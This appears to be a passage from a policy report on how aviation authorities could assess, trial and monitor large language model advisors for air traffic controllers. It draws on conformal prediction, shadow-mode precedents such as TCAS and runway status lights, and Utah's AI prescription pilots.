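Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the checker and the recovery function must meet the assurance level that the function itself would have needed. For a function at level A, the highest, engineers would build the probe to level A. The language model itself could then meet a lower level. EASA does not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B, so this may be the only way to use a language model for such a function.

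*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes current practice, which requires the learned part to reach at least level C even with a level A checker. The checker must correctly detect every failure of the learned part in all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the checker. Separate hardware can help meet the last condition. Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet the first two for machine learning, and the table of missed problems suggests that a conflict probe would not detect every failure.

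They also point out that a designer may claim the reduction only once. An applicant who has already argued for level C because the controller will catch bad advice can't use the probe to argue for a lower level. The most defensible claim is that the probe prevents the display of turns predicted to lead to a loss of separation. This covers only one hazard, and the applicant needs other evidence for the rest.

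Level C is also about as far as learned systems have got. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (August 2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected applications, such as recognising runway signs. They write that the standard methods are not sufficient at higher levels.

### Safety nets for neural networks

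Christensen and colleagues at DLR study a "safety net" that gives a stronger guarantee than a conflict probe can. Here the term means a list of corrections to a neural network, though in air traffic control it usually means a warning such as the conflict alert. Their example is the ACAS X table of advisories, which needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory. That is too much for current aircraft computers, so researchers train small neural networks to reproduce the table.

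The networks make some mistakes, so the researchers run the networks on every entry in the table and store the correct answer wherever a network is wrong. In operation, the software first checks this list of exceptions and runs the network only if the situation isn't there.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
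| Total size with the exceptions | 5 megabytes | 223 megabytes |

The combined system agrees with the table in 100% of the situations the table lists. A worse network would only need a longer list of corrections. Real aircraft also fly between the table's points, so the software rounds each situation to the nearest listed one, and the guarantee doesn't cover the effect of that rounding. The tables are simplified research versions, and the full ACAS X specification has far more situations. Agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table's advice is right.

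The method can't work for free-form language, because it needs a complete list of inputs with a correct answer for each. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10<sup>30</sup> ten-word combinations. Testing them all at a billion checks a second would take about 30 trillion years. If engineers did have the correct answer to every input, they could use that list instead of the language model.

### Choosing among solutions that a solver has computed

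Limiting what a language model can recommend is easier than limiting what people can say to it. In DLR's prototype Air-traffic-control Language Interface (ALI), a conventional solver computes ways to resolve a conflict, and the model selects among them according to the controller's wishes. Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution*, explain that solvers with fixed goals can't follow controllers' changing preferences.

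DLR-KI, DLR's AI software group, has published a demonstration that starts with two simulated aircraft on a collision course. The solver lists possible solutions. The model removes those that break the controller's written rules, which might include "don't turn aircraft that are about to descend", and sorts the rest. The software then schedules the commands from the best solution. An advisor would have to stop before scheduling the commands and show the solution to the controller.

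| Error | With a solver and a selecting model |
|---|---|
| Inventing an impossible manoeuvre | Removed, if the model can only return the number of a listed solution |
| Miscalculating the distance between aircraft | Moved to the solver, which engineers can check conventionally |
| Misunderstanding the controller's wishes | Remains |
| Removing the best solution, or all of them | Remains |
| Using wrong radar data or missing an aircraft | Remains |

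If every solution on the list keeps the aircraft apart, a bad choice by the model wastes fuel or adds work but shouldn't cause a collision. Since the worst effect of a mistake sets the assurance level, the model could qualify for a lower level, while the strict requirements would apply to the solver.

There is still little evidence that the model selects well. Berro and colleagues tested it on artificial rules and solutions in several minimal scenarios. The model succeeded in most cases, but they also list limitations of language models that future designs must consider. The published software was tested with two versions of Llama 3.1, which are now old.

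Language models can make many errors when interpreting instructions. In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, Xue, Verma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn controllers' phrases into simulator commands, with 71% accuracy. Their software checked for errors such as nonexistent commands, but that check would not catch a valid command for the wrong aircraft.

A short list of options is also not enough if nobody has checked them. In a separate part of the same study, a small model chose among five heading changes to avoid other aircraft. Training raised its best success rate from 65.9% to 96.1%, still leaving about one failure in 26. In ALI, by contrast, the solver is supposed to list only turns that work.

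A solver may miss good solutions too. The rule-based program in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) tries a library of strategies in a fixed priority order and doesn't examine every possibility. A language model can't select a solution that the program never lists. The fixed order also shows that software can represent some preferences without a language model. If controllers mostly want "height changes before turns", a button that sets this order would be faster and far easier to certify than a language model.

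Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend still narrower work for current models, outside the control loop: drafting routine transmissions, supporting training simulators and screening recorded radio calls.

### Letting the model abstain

An advisor can also avoid errors by abstaining when its uncertainty exceeds a limit, but that limit is hard to choose. Conformal prediction sets it using past cases whose correct answers are known, and gives a mathematical guarantee without assuming that the model's stated confidence is accurate.

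Suppose instructors have chosen the best solution in each of 99 past conflicts. The model scores every solution, with higher scores for those it rates worse. Engineers set a limit at the 90th lowest score among the instructors' 99 choices. In a new conflict, the software keeps every solution that scores no higher than this limit. The solution the instructors would choose has at least a 90% chance of being among them.

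The guarantee holds because, if the new conflict resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. For *n* past cases and an accepted miss rate *α*, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives the limit's position as (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up.

This formula shows why conformal prediction can't replace large tests. For a miss rate of one in 100,000, engineers need at least 99,999 past cases. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so the software has to keep every solution.

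Coverage also differs from the accuracy of the advice the controller sees. Suppose the advisor displays advice only when one solution remains, which happens in 200 of 1,000 conflicts. The 90% guarantee allows 100 misses in total, and all of them could be among those 200. Half of the displayed advice would then be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the error rate among the answers the model gives, which is the figure an authority should request.

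Free text is also harder to check, because "turn left 20 degrees" and "fly heading 250" may be the same correct answer. Some methods use software to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* warns that such software can accept incomplete or misleading responses. Having the model choose from a numbered list of solutions avoids this problem.

### Why an average guarantee can fail in an emergency

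All of these calculations assume exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the past cases used to set the limit. Cases from quiet summer days don't meet this assumption for a winter storm. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) improved coverage on exam questions from unfamiliar subjects by giving more weight to similar past questions, but this helps only if similar cases exist. *GURU* (2026) notes that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check is most needed.

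Average coverage can be correct even when the advice fails in every emergency. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conflicts involve an emergency, and the software misses the right solution in all 100. If it also misses 900 of the 9,900 ordinary conflicts, it misses 1,000 in total and still achieves 90% coverage.

Medical researchers have found this pattern. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that sets with 90% average coverage can omit melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, too often and include harmless moles more often than necessary. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that good coverage of the easy majority hid poor coverage of high-risk patients in predictions about Alzheimer's disease.

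Without further assumptions, no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual case from a finite amount of data, as Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*. A partial remedy is to set a separate limit for each known group of cases, such as emergencies. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) explains that the standard version of this remedy works only for groups that don't overlap. In practice groups can overlap, as when an aircraft has an engine failure in a storm.

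Each group also needs enough cases. The Alzheimer's study restored coverage for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, where fewer than 20 patients were available for setting the limit. For a 1% miss rate, a group needs at least 99 cases. A control centre that sees two engine failures a year would need about 50 years to collect them. Simulating failures would be quicker, but the guarantee would then depend on how closely the simulations resemble real failures.

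An advisor should not rely on its own uncertainty to recognise an emergency. Ordinary software can withhold advice about any aircraft that transmits the emergency transponder code, and the controller can press a button to do the same when a pilot declares an emergency by radio.

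## What evidence should be required at each stage of introduction?

Developers should test a language model advisor on recorded traffic, then in a simulator, then on live traffic with its output hidden, and finally in a few working sectors. The results at each stage should meet thresholds set in advance. This sequence suits advice given several minutes ahead. It doesn't make a language model acceptable for advice that arrives with seconds left, because the controller can't check such advice and nobody has shown that a language model is reliable enough to follow unchecked.

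### Three possible rules

An authority could keep language models out of any control loop in which the user can't check the advice in time. Most arguments for approving imperfect advice rely on a person to catch the errors, but a person with ten seconds often can't. The rule is also easy to enforce. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy follows a similar one for medical AI. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has kept emergency and acute care out of its trials, and it is less willing to test a tool if a wrong answer would do serious harm or harm that is hard to undo.

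The onboard collision avoidance system TCAS is hard to reconcile with a ban on advice that people have no time to check. It typically tells pilots to climb or descend less than 25 seconds before a possible collision, and they are supposed to obey at once. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), a report to the US Congress, describes another example, a device that warns pilots they are about to fly into the ground. In December 1974 the FAA gave airlines a year to install it. Early versions gave so many false alarms that pilots lost confidence in them. Crashes of this kind still fell sharply, and in the later ones the crews had ignored the warning or turned it off. People can therefore be safer following advice they have no time to check. A ban makes sense only for tools whose errors nobody has measured well enough to justify immediate obedience, and language models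 are currently among those tools.

Another option is to hold language models to the standard of any other software whose failure would have the same effect. An error that sends an aircraft the wrong way is just as dangerous to passengers whether it comes from a rule or a neural network, and a lower standard would reward developers for choosing the technology that is hardest to check. EASA's position is close to this. It writes that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but it accepts different kinds of evidence for learned behaviour.

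Holding all tools to the same standard could exclude one that would prevent accidents. Suppose an advisor finds nine out of ten of the conflicts that tired controllers overlook at night, and almost never gives bad advice. It could still fail certification because no engineer can trace its advice to a written requirement. Meanwhile, the ordinary conflict alert would stay in service even though most of its alerts are unnecessary.

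The third option is to admit an advisor if controllers who use it are shown to be safer than controllers who don't. This rule is based on the outcome that matters, and it includes the accidents that happen before a useful tool is approved. The Office of Technology Assessment used similar reasoning when it recommended that airlines introduce TCAS as soon as possible under close monitoring. Lee and colleagues describe "no worse than baseline" arguments for AI systems, but point out that the baseline is often a person or an older system that nobody formally certified.

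A bad baseline can make a mediocre tool look good. In 2002, a controller at Zurich was working alone at night when two aircraft collided over Überlingen. Suppose lone controllers at such a centre allow 30 losses of separation a year, an advisor would cut this to 20, and a second controller would cut it to 10. The advisor does well in a comparison with lone controllers, but approving it in place of the second controller would leave twice as many losses of separation as proper staffing.

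The most defensible policy combines parts of all three. The conventional software around the model should meet the usual standard, and the acceptable rate of harm should be the same as for other tools. Controllers using the advisor should be at least as safe as a properly staffed team without it. Where there is no time to check the advice, language models should not be used until someone has shown that following them unchecked is safe.

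### Grading uses by time

For most of the uses below, the worst effect of bad advice is a collision, so severity alone doesn't distinguish them. The time budgets are approximate, and the requirements are proposals.

| Use | Time budget | Worst effect of bad advice | Who or what can check it | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting flights hours ahead | Hours | Delays or an overloaded sector | Several planners, using forecasts | Replay, shadow mode and workload monitoring |
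| Thinning out traffic up to an hour ahead | 20 minutes or more | An overloaded controller | A planner, using predicted flight paths | The same, plus simulation |
| Resolving a conflict 8 to 15 minutes ahead | 5 minutes or more | Collision | The controller and a conflict probe | All five stages described below |
| Resolving a conflict after a 90-second alert | 15 to 35 seconds | Collision | A probe, and the controller in part | No language model advice for now |
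| Preventing a collision on a runway | Usually well under 30 seconds | Collision | Nobody | Conventional software that warns the pilot directly |
| Avoiding a collision in the air | A few seconds | Collision | Nobody | Dedicated collision avoidance systems only |

In *Operational Evaluation of Runway Status Lights*, Eggert, Howes and colleagues studied 167 runway conflicts from 1997 to 2000 in which aircraft came within 100 feet of each other at dangerous speeds. In about four-fifths of them, a controller would have had no time to pass on a warning, so even perfect advice to the controller would have come too late. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory therefore developed automatic red lights in the pavement that warn pilots directly when a runway is unsafe to enter.

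More time doesn't always make advice easy to check. A planner with three hours may still be unable to judge a recommendation from a tool like the FAA's SMART, which combines 200 streams of data. If nobody can realistically check the result even with a long time budget, the authority should require the evidence for the next row down.

### An advisor for en-route conflicts

A hypothetical advisor for the third row suggests only height changes, and only when two aircraft in an en-route sector are due to lose separation in 8 to 15 minutes. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* gives 15 minutes as the usual look-ahead in such sectors. A conventional conflict probe checks every suggestion before it appears.

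The eight-minute cut-off leaves the controller more than five minutes to check the advice, if speaking to the pilot, the pilot's response and the manoeuvre together take the 162 seconds allowed in the DLR student report on handovers. That falls to just over three minutes if the controller wants the manoeuvre finished before an ordinary conflict alert would sound, two minutes ahead of the conflict.

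Existing practice requires a hazard assessment, a software assurance level and strict version control before any trial. No existing rule sets pass marks for a language model advisor, so every mark in this table is a proposal.

| Stage | Question | Measure | Comparison | Illustrative pass mark | Result that stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Is the advice sound in this sector's traffic? | Dangerous, late and unhelpful suggestions | A conventional solver | No dangerous suggestion in 300,000 cases, and more useful advice than the solver | One dangerous suggestion, or no gain over the solver |
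| Simulation | Do controllers catch bad advice? | Planted errors followed; conflicts resolved late | The same controllers without the advisor | At most 4 of 100 planted errors followed, and no more late resolutions | A fifth error followed, or a loss of separation after the advisor fails |
| Shadow mode | Do the results hold on live data? | As in replay, plus faults and missed deadlines | Replay results and controllers' real instructions | One year without a dangerous suggestion, and 99.9% of answers on time | One dangerous suggestion, or clearly worse results than in replay |
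| Limited use | Are controllers as safe with it in real work? | Conflict alerts that controllers needed | Randomly chosen shifts without it | 95% confidence that needed alerts have not risen by more than 25% | A loss of separation to which the advice contributed |
| Wider use | Does it stay safe across sectors and over time? | The same, plus controllers' unaided skill | Sectors still waiting for the advisor | No dangerous suggestion in 3 million replayed cases, and no fall in skill | Declining skill, or conflicting advice between sectors |

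Stopping means developers find the cause, fix it and repeat the tests it affects. Eggert and colleagues describe an early version of the runway lights in Boston that gave too many false alerts because the ground radar was poor. The FAA put off using it, and the agency and the laboratory then worked on better tracking and restarted the project in 2001.

### Replay and simulation

In the replay stage, the advisor receives recorded radar data one moment at a time, without seeing what happened next. A simulator works out the result of each suggestion, including the delay before the aircraft starts to climb or descend. The simulator should also check that the aircraft would stay apart for 15 minutes without further instructions. *A Future Capabilities Agent* uses this check for its rule-based program, in case radio contact fails.

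At ten suggestions an hour, one sector would need 3.4 years of recordings to supply 300,000 cases. Developers can add recordings from similar sectors, but they should first remove periods with routes or procedures that no longer apply.

The comparison with a conventional solver can make the later stages unnecessary. If ordinary software suggests equally good height changes, an air traffic organisation has no reason to accept the extra risk of a language model. Testers should also run the advisor at full speed on the computers it will use in service. CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with a NATS researcher, describes a program that had to plan less far ahead to take the controllers' exam in real time. It then struggled with long-term planning and failed.

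Simulation tests the controllers as well as the software. In one possible design, 50 controllers work several shifts, and each receives two planted errors among hundreds of sound suggestions. If they follow no more than 4 of the 100 errors, testers can be 95% confident that controllers would follow fewer than one in ten such errors. This holds only if the planted errors are representative of those the probe would let through, such as a descent meant for another aircraft. The doctors in the earlier experiments did much worse, but they had no comparable training in rejecting wrong advice.

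Suppose the advisor makes one dangerous suggestion in 100,000 and controllers follow one in ten of these. In a single sector, a controller would follow a dangerous suggestion about once in 11 years. In a centre with 20 sectors, this would happen once every seven months. An error rate that is tolerable for a trial in one sector is therefore too high for the whole centre, so the limit for wider use is ten times stricter, at one in a million. At that rate, a controller in the centre would follow a dangerous suggestion about once every six years.

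Losses of separation are too rare to compare in a simulator, so testers need to compare a more common event, such as conflicts that controllers resolve late. The runway study supports this approach. US airports recorded 1,369 runway incursions from 1997 to 2000 but only two accidents. Eggert and colleagues found that the most dangerous incursions had much the same geometry as the milder ones, so preventing incursions in general should prevent the dangerous ones too. Developers of an advisor would have to show that late resolutions resemble losses of separation in the same way.

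Instructors should also grade a sample of sessions without knowing whether the controller had the advisor, because Carvell and colleagues argue that good controlling is too difficult to reduce to numbers.

### Shadow mode and its precedents

Aviation used shadow mode long before language models existed. From November 1981 to March 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew an early version of TCAS on two Boeing 727s in scheduled service. The crews could not see its output, so engineers could measure its behavior without affecting the flights.

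The runway lights went through a similar stage. The phases of that programme were engineering development, shadow operations and operational evaluation (Kuffner, 2002). In the shadow phase at Dallas/Fort Worth, the lights appeared only on a computer monitor, and staff compared them with the view from the control tower. The required performance rose at each phase, from one error in 200 take-offs and landings to one in 225 and then one in 250. Kuffner's plan was to start the operational evaluation in fiscal year 2003, but it took place in 2005. An air traffic organisation should likewise let the schedule slip when necessary and keep the pass marks fixed.

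A year of live output is too much for anyone to watch. Eggert and colleagues had software flag anything unusual, and deliberately set it to flag too much. Analysts then replayed the flagged events with the radio recordings, and could often tell from what happened next whether a puzzling radar track had been a real aircraft. Assessors of an advisor could work the same way, but they should also review a random sample of unflagged suggestions to find errors the software misses.

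A year in one sector would produce about 88,000 suggestions and include both summer storms and winter winds. If the true rate of dangerous suggestions were one in 100,000, the advisor would have a 58% chance of making at least one and failing; at one in a million, the chance would be 8%. The pass mark therefore favours advisors much safer than the replay test alone can establish.

Shadow mode is harder to interpret for an advisor than for a warning light, which can be checked against the traffic at that moment. Advice is about the future, which the controller's instructions soon change. If the advisor suggests a descent and the controller turns the aircraft instead, only a simulation can estimate what the descent would have done. Project Bluebird, the British research programme behind the machine version of the controllers' exam, plans to use simulation in this way. According to Aerospace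 America, its software will send instructions to digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers will compare its performance with that of the controllers at Swanwick.

Controllers can't see the advice in shadow mode, so it also can't distract or mislead anyone. A year of perfect advice in shadow mode is therefore no evidence about what controllers will do once they can read it.

### From one sector to many

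The next step in both precedents was real use under restrictions. Piedmont's crews were first able to see TCAS in 1987, but they could use its information only in good visibility, when they could also look for the other aircraft. One aircraft flew with TCAS for ten months, and the system gave more alerts than expected. At Dallas/Fort Worth, the lights operated on one runway for three months, and controllers had final authority over the system. The engineers postponed a second type of light, which tells pilots not to take off, because it needed more accurate tracking.

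An advisor's first users could likewise work in one sector, with traffic they can manage without it. If the advisor is on during a randomly chosen half of the shifts, the organisation can compare the two halves by counting alerts about conflicts that controllers had not already dealt with. With 110 such alerts in each half, it could be 95% confident that the advisor had not increased them by more than about 25%. At two such alerts a day, this would take less than four months. Ruling out a 10% increase would take about 600 alerts in each half, or 20 months.

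The organisation has to decide what counts as an error before the trial. In the Dallas evaluation, Eggert and colleagues recorded 114 errors in 27,000 take-offs and landings. About half were lights that came on when they should not have. That is roughly one in 470 operations, and the goal was one in 2,000. The system came very close to the goal if we count only the false lights that someone was in a position to see. Both counts are informative, but an organisation that chose between them after seeing the results could easily turn a failure into a pass.

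Some problems appear only when many people use a tool at once. By early 1989, no more than two airliners with TCAS had ever flown at the same time, yet Congress had required the whole fleet to have it by the end of 1991. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended equipping 15% to 30% of the fleet first and studying the results for a year. One open question it listed was what would happen when pilots reacted to TCAS in ways its designers had not planned for. The Tupolev's crew did so thirteen years later over Überlingen, when they descended against TCAS's advice.

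The same share of a centre with 20 sectors would be three to six sectors. These should include busy neighbouring sectors, because two advisors that each make sensible suggestions could send aircraft towards the same height at the boundary. The centre would need about 21 months of recordings from all its sectors to supply the 3 million replay cases.

Results from wider use also need careful reading. AVweb's *FAA Completes Runway Status Lights Rollout* quotes an FAA finding that the average rate of runway incursions fell by 52% at 15 airports with runway status lights. This is encouraging, although other safety measures may have contributed. The FAA also counted 15,484 "potential saves". That equals more than 40 years of incursions at the mid-2000s national rate of about one a day, so most of these saves probably did not prevent an incursion. An organisation could inflate an advisor's record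 in the same way by counting a prevented conflict every time a controller accepted a suggestion.

### Utah's stepwise prescriptions

Utah is testing a different kind of staged approval, in which human review becomes lighter as results accumulate. Under a one-year pilot, software from Nolla Health can issue initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

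Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the second stage alone covers 500 patients and has daily reviews. The state's published answers describe two physicians checking each early case, then weekly reviews, then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the software moves to the next stage, with lighter review, only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its decisions and it never misses a "hard stop", such as a patient who is pregnant or under 18. These standards are reasonable for acne creams, since most mistakes are mild and a physician who finds one the next day can change the treatment.

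Thresholds of 95% agreement and a hundred cases without a serious error would be far too weak for conflicts between aircraft. With 240 suggestions a day in one sector, 95% agreement would mean 12 disagreements a day. A hundred cases without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate is below about 3%, and the advisor would reach a hundred cases before the end of its first day.

The steps also transfer poorly to decisions made in seconds. An acne prescription can wait for a physician's approval, but advice during a conflict between aircraft loses its value while a second person reviews it, and a review the next day is too late to keep the aircraft apart. Moving one aircraft can also endanger several others, whereas one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's.

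An authority should not loosen human review of an advisor from one stage to the next. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. With an advisor, that can happen without anyone deciding it, as controllers come to trust the tool and check it less. The authority should therefore expand where the advisor works, and for which traffic, while keeping the same checks on every suggestion.

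An earlier pilot in Utah uses software from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The software could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed this to 250 for each group of medicines, so good results with one group no longer count for another. An advisor that has done well with height changes should similarly have to start again with replay before it suggests turns.

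### After approval

Approval is based on a particular model, kind of traffic and set of controller habits, all of which can change. The middle column below describes existing duties in Europe, except for the row on updates, which comes from the general aviation guidance on software changes.

| Duty | Already required | Proposed addition for an advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record radio calls and radar data | Store each input, prompt, model version and answer, when it appeared and what the controller did |
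| Incident reporting | Report losses of separation within 72 hours | Report any dangerous suggestion within 24 hours, even if the controller rejected it |
| Detecting changed conditions | Set criteria for monitoring a changed system | Compare traffic, delays and rejection rates with those in the approved evidence every week |
| Updates | Analyse the effects of a change and repeat the affected checks | Repeat the replay and simulation, then run the new version in shadow mode |
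| Withdrawal | The authority can limit or suspend an organisation's certificate | Let the shift supervisor switch the advisor off at once, without having to justify it first |

The 24-hour limit follows Utah's rule for severe harm and critical failures, which also returns the software to full physician review. An advisor should likewise return to shadow mode during the investigation. Reporting wrong suggestions that controllers rejected matters because these errors are much more common than accidents and can reveal the same fault.

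EASA suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and misuse. The rejection rate is a simple first measure. Suppose controllers in one sector normally reject 20% of 1,680 suggestions a week, or 336. If each decision were independent, chance alone would rarely take the number outside the range from 287 to 385. More rejections than that could mean that the advice has become worse or the traffic has changed. Fewer could mean either that the advice has improved or that controllers have stopped checking it, so a move outside the range in either direction should lead to a review.

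When the organisation wants to adopt a new version of the model, it can run that version in shadow mode while controllers keep using the old one. Assessors can then concentrate on cases where the two versions disagree. The simulation also needs new planted errors, because controllers who catch the old version's mistakes may not notice the new version's.

Who has the power to stop a tool should be settled before anyone needs to use that power. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board could only advise, while state officials had the authority to change or cancel the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That reason was fair at that stage, but it would not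 apply once physicians review only a sample.

An air traffic organisation should name the people who can suspend its advisor, including someone who isn't responsible for delays or costs. Switching it back on should require a written explanation of the fault and new test results. The centre should also accept no more traffic than its staff can manage without the advisor, so that suspending it remains practical.
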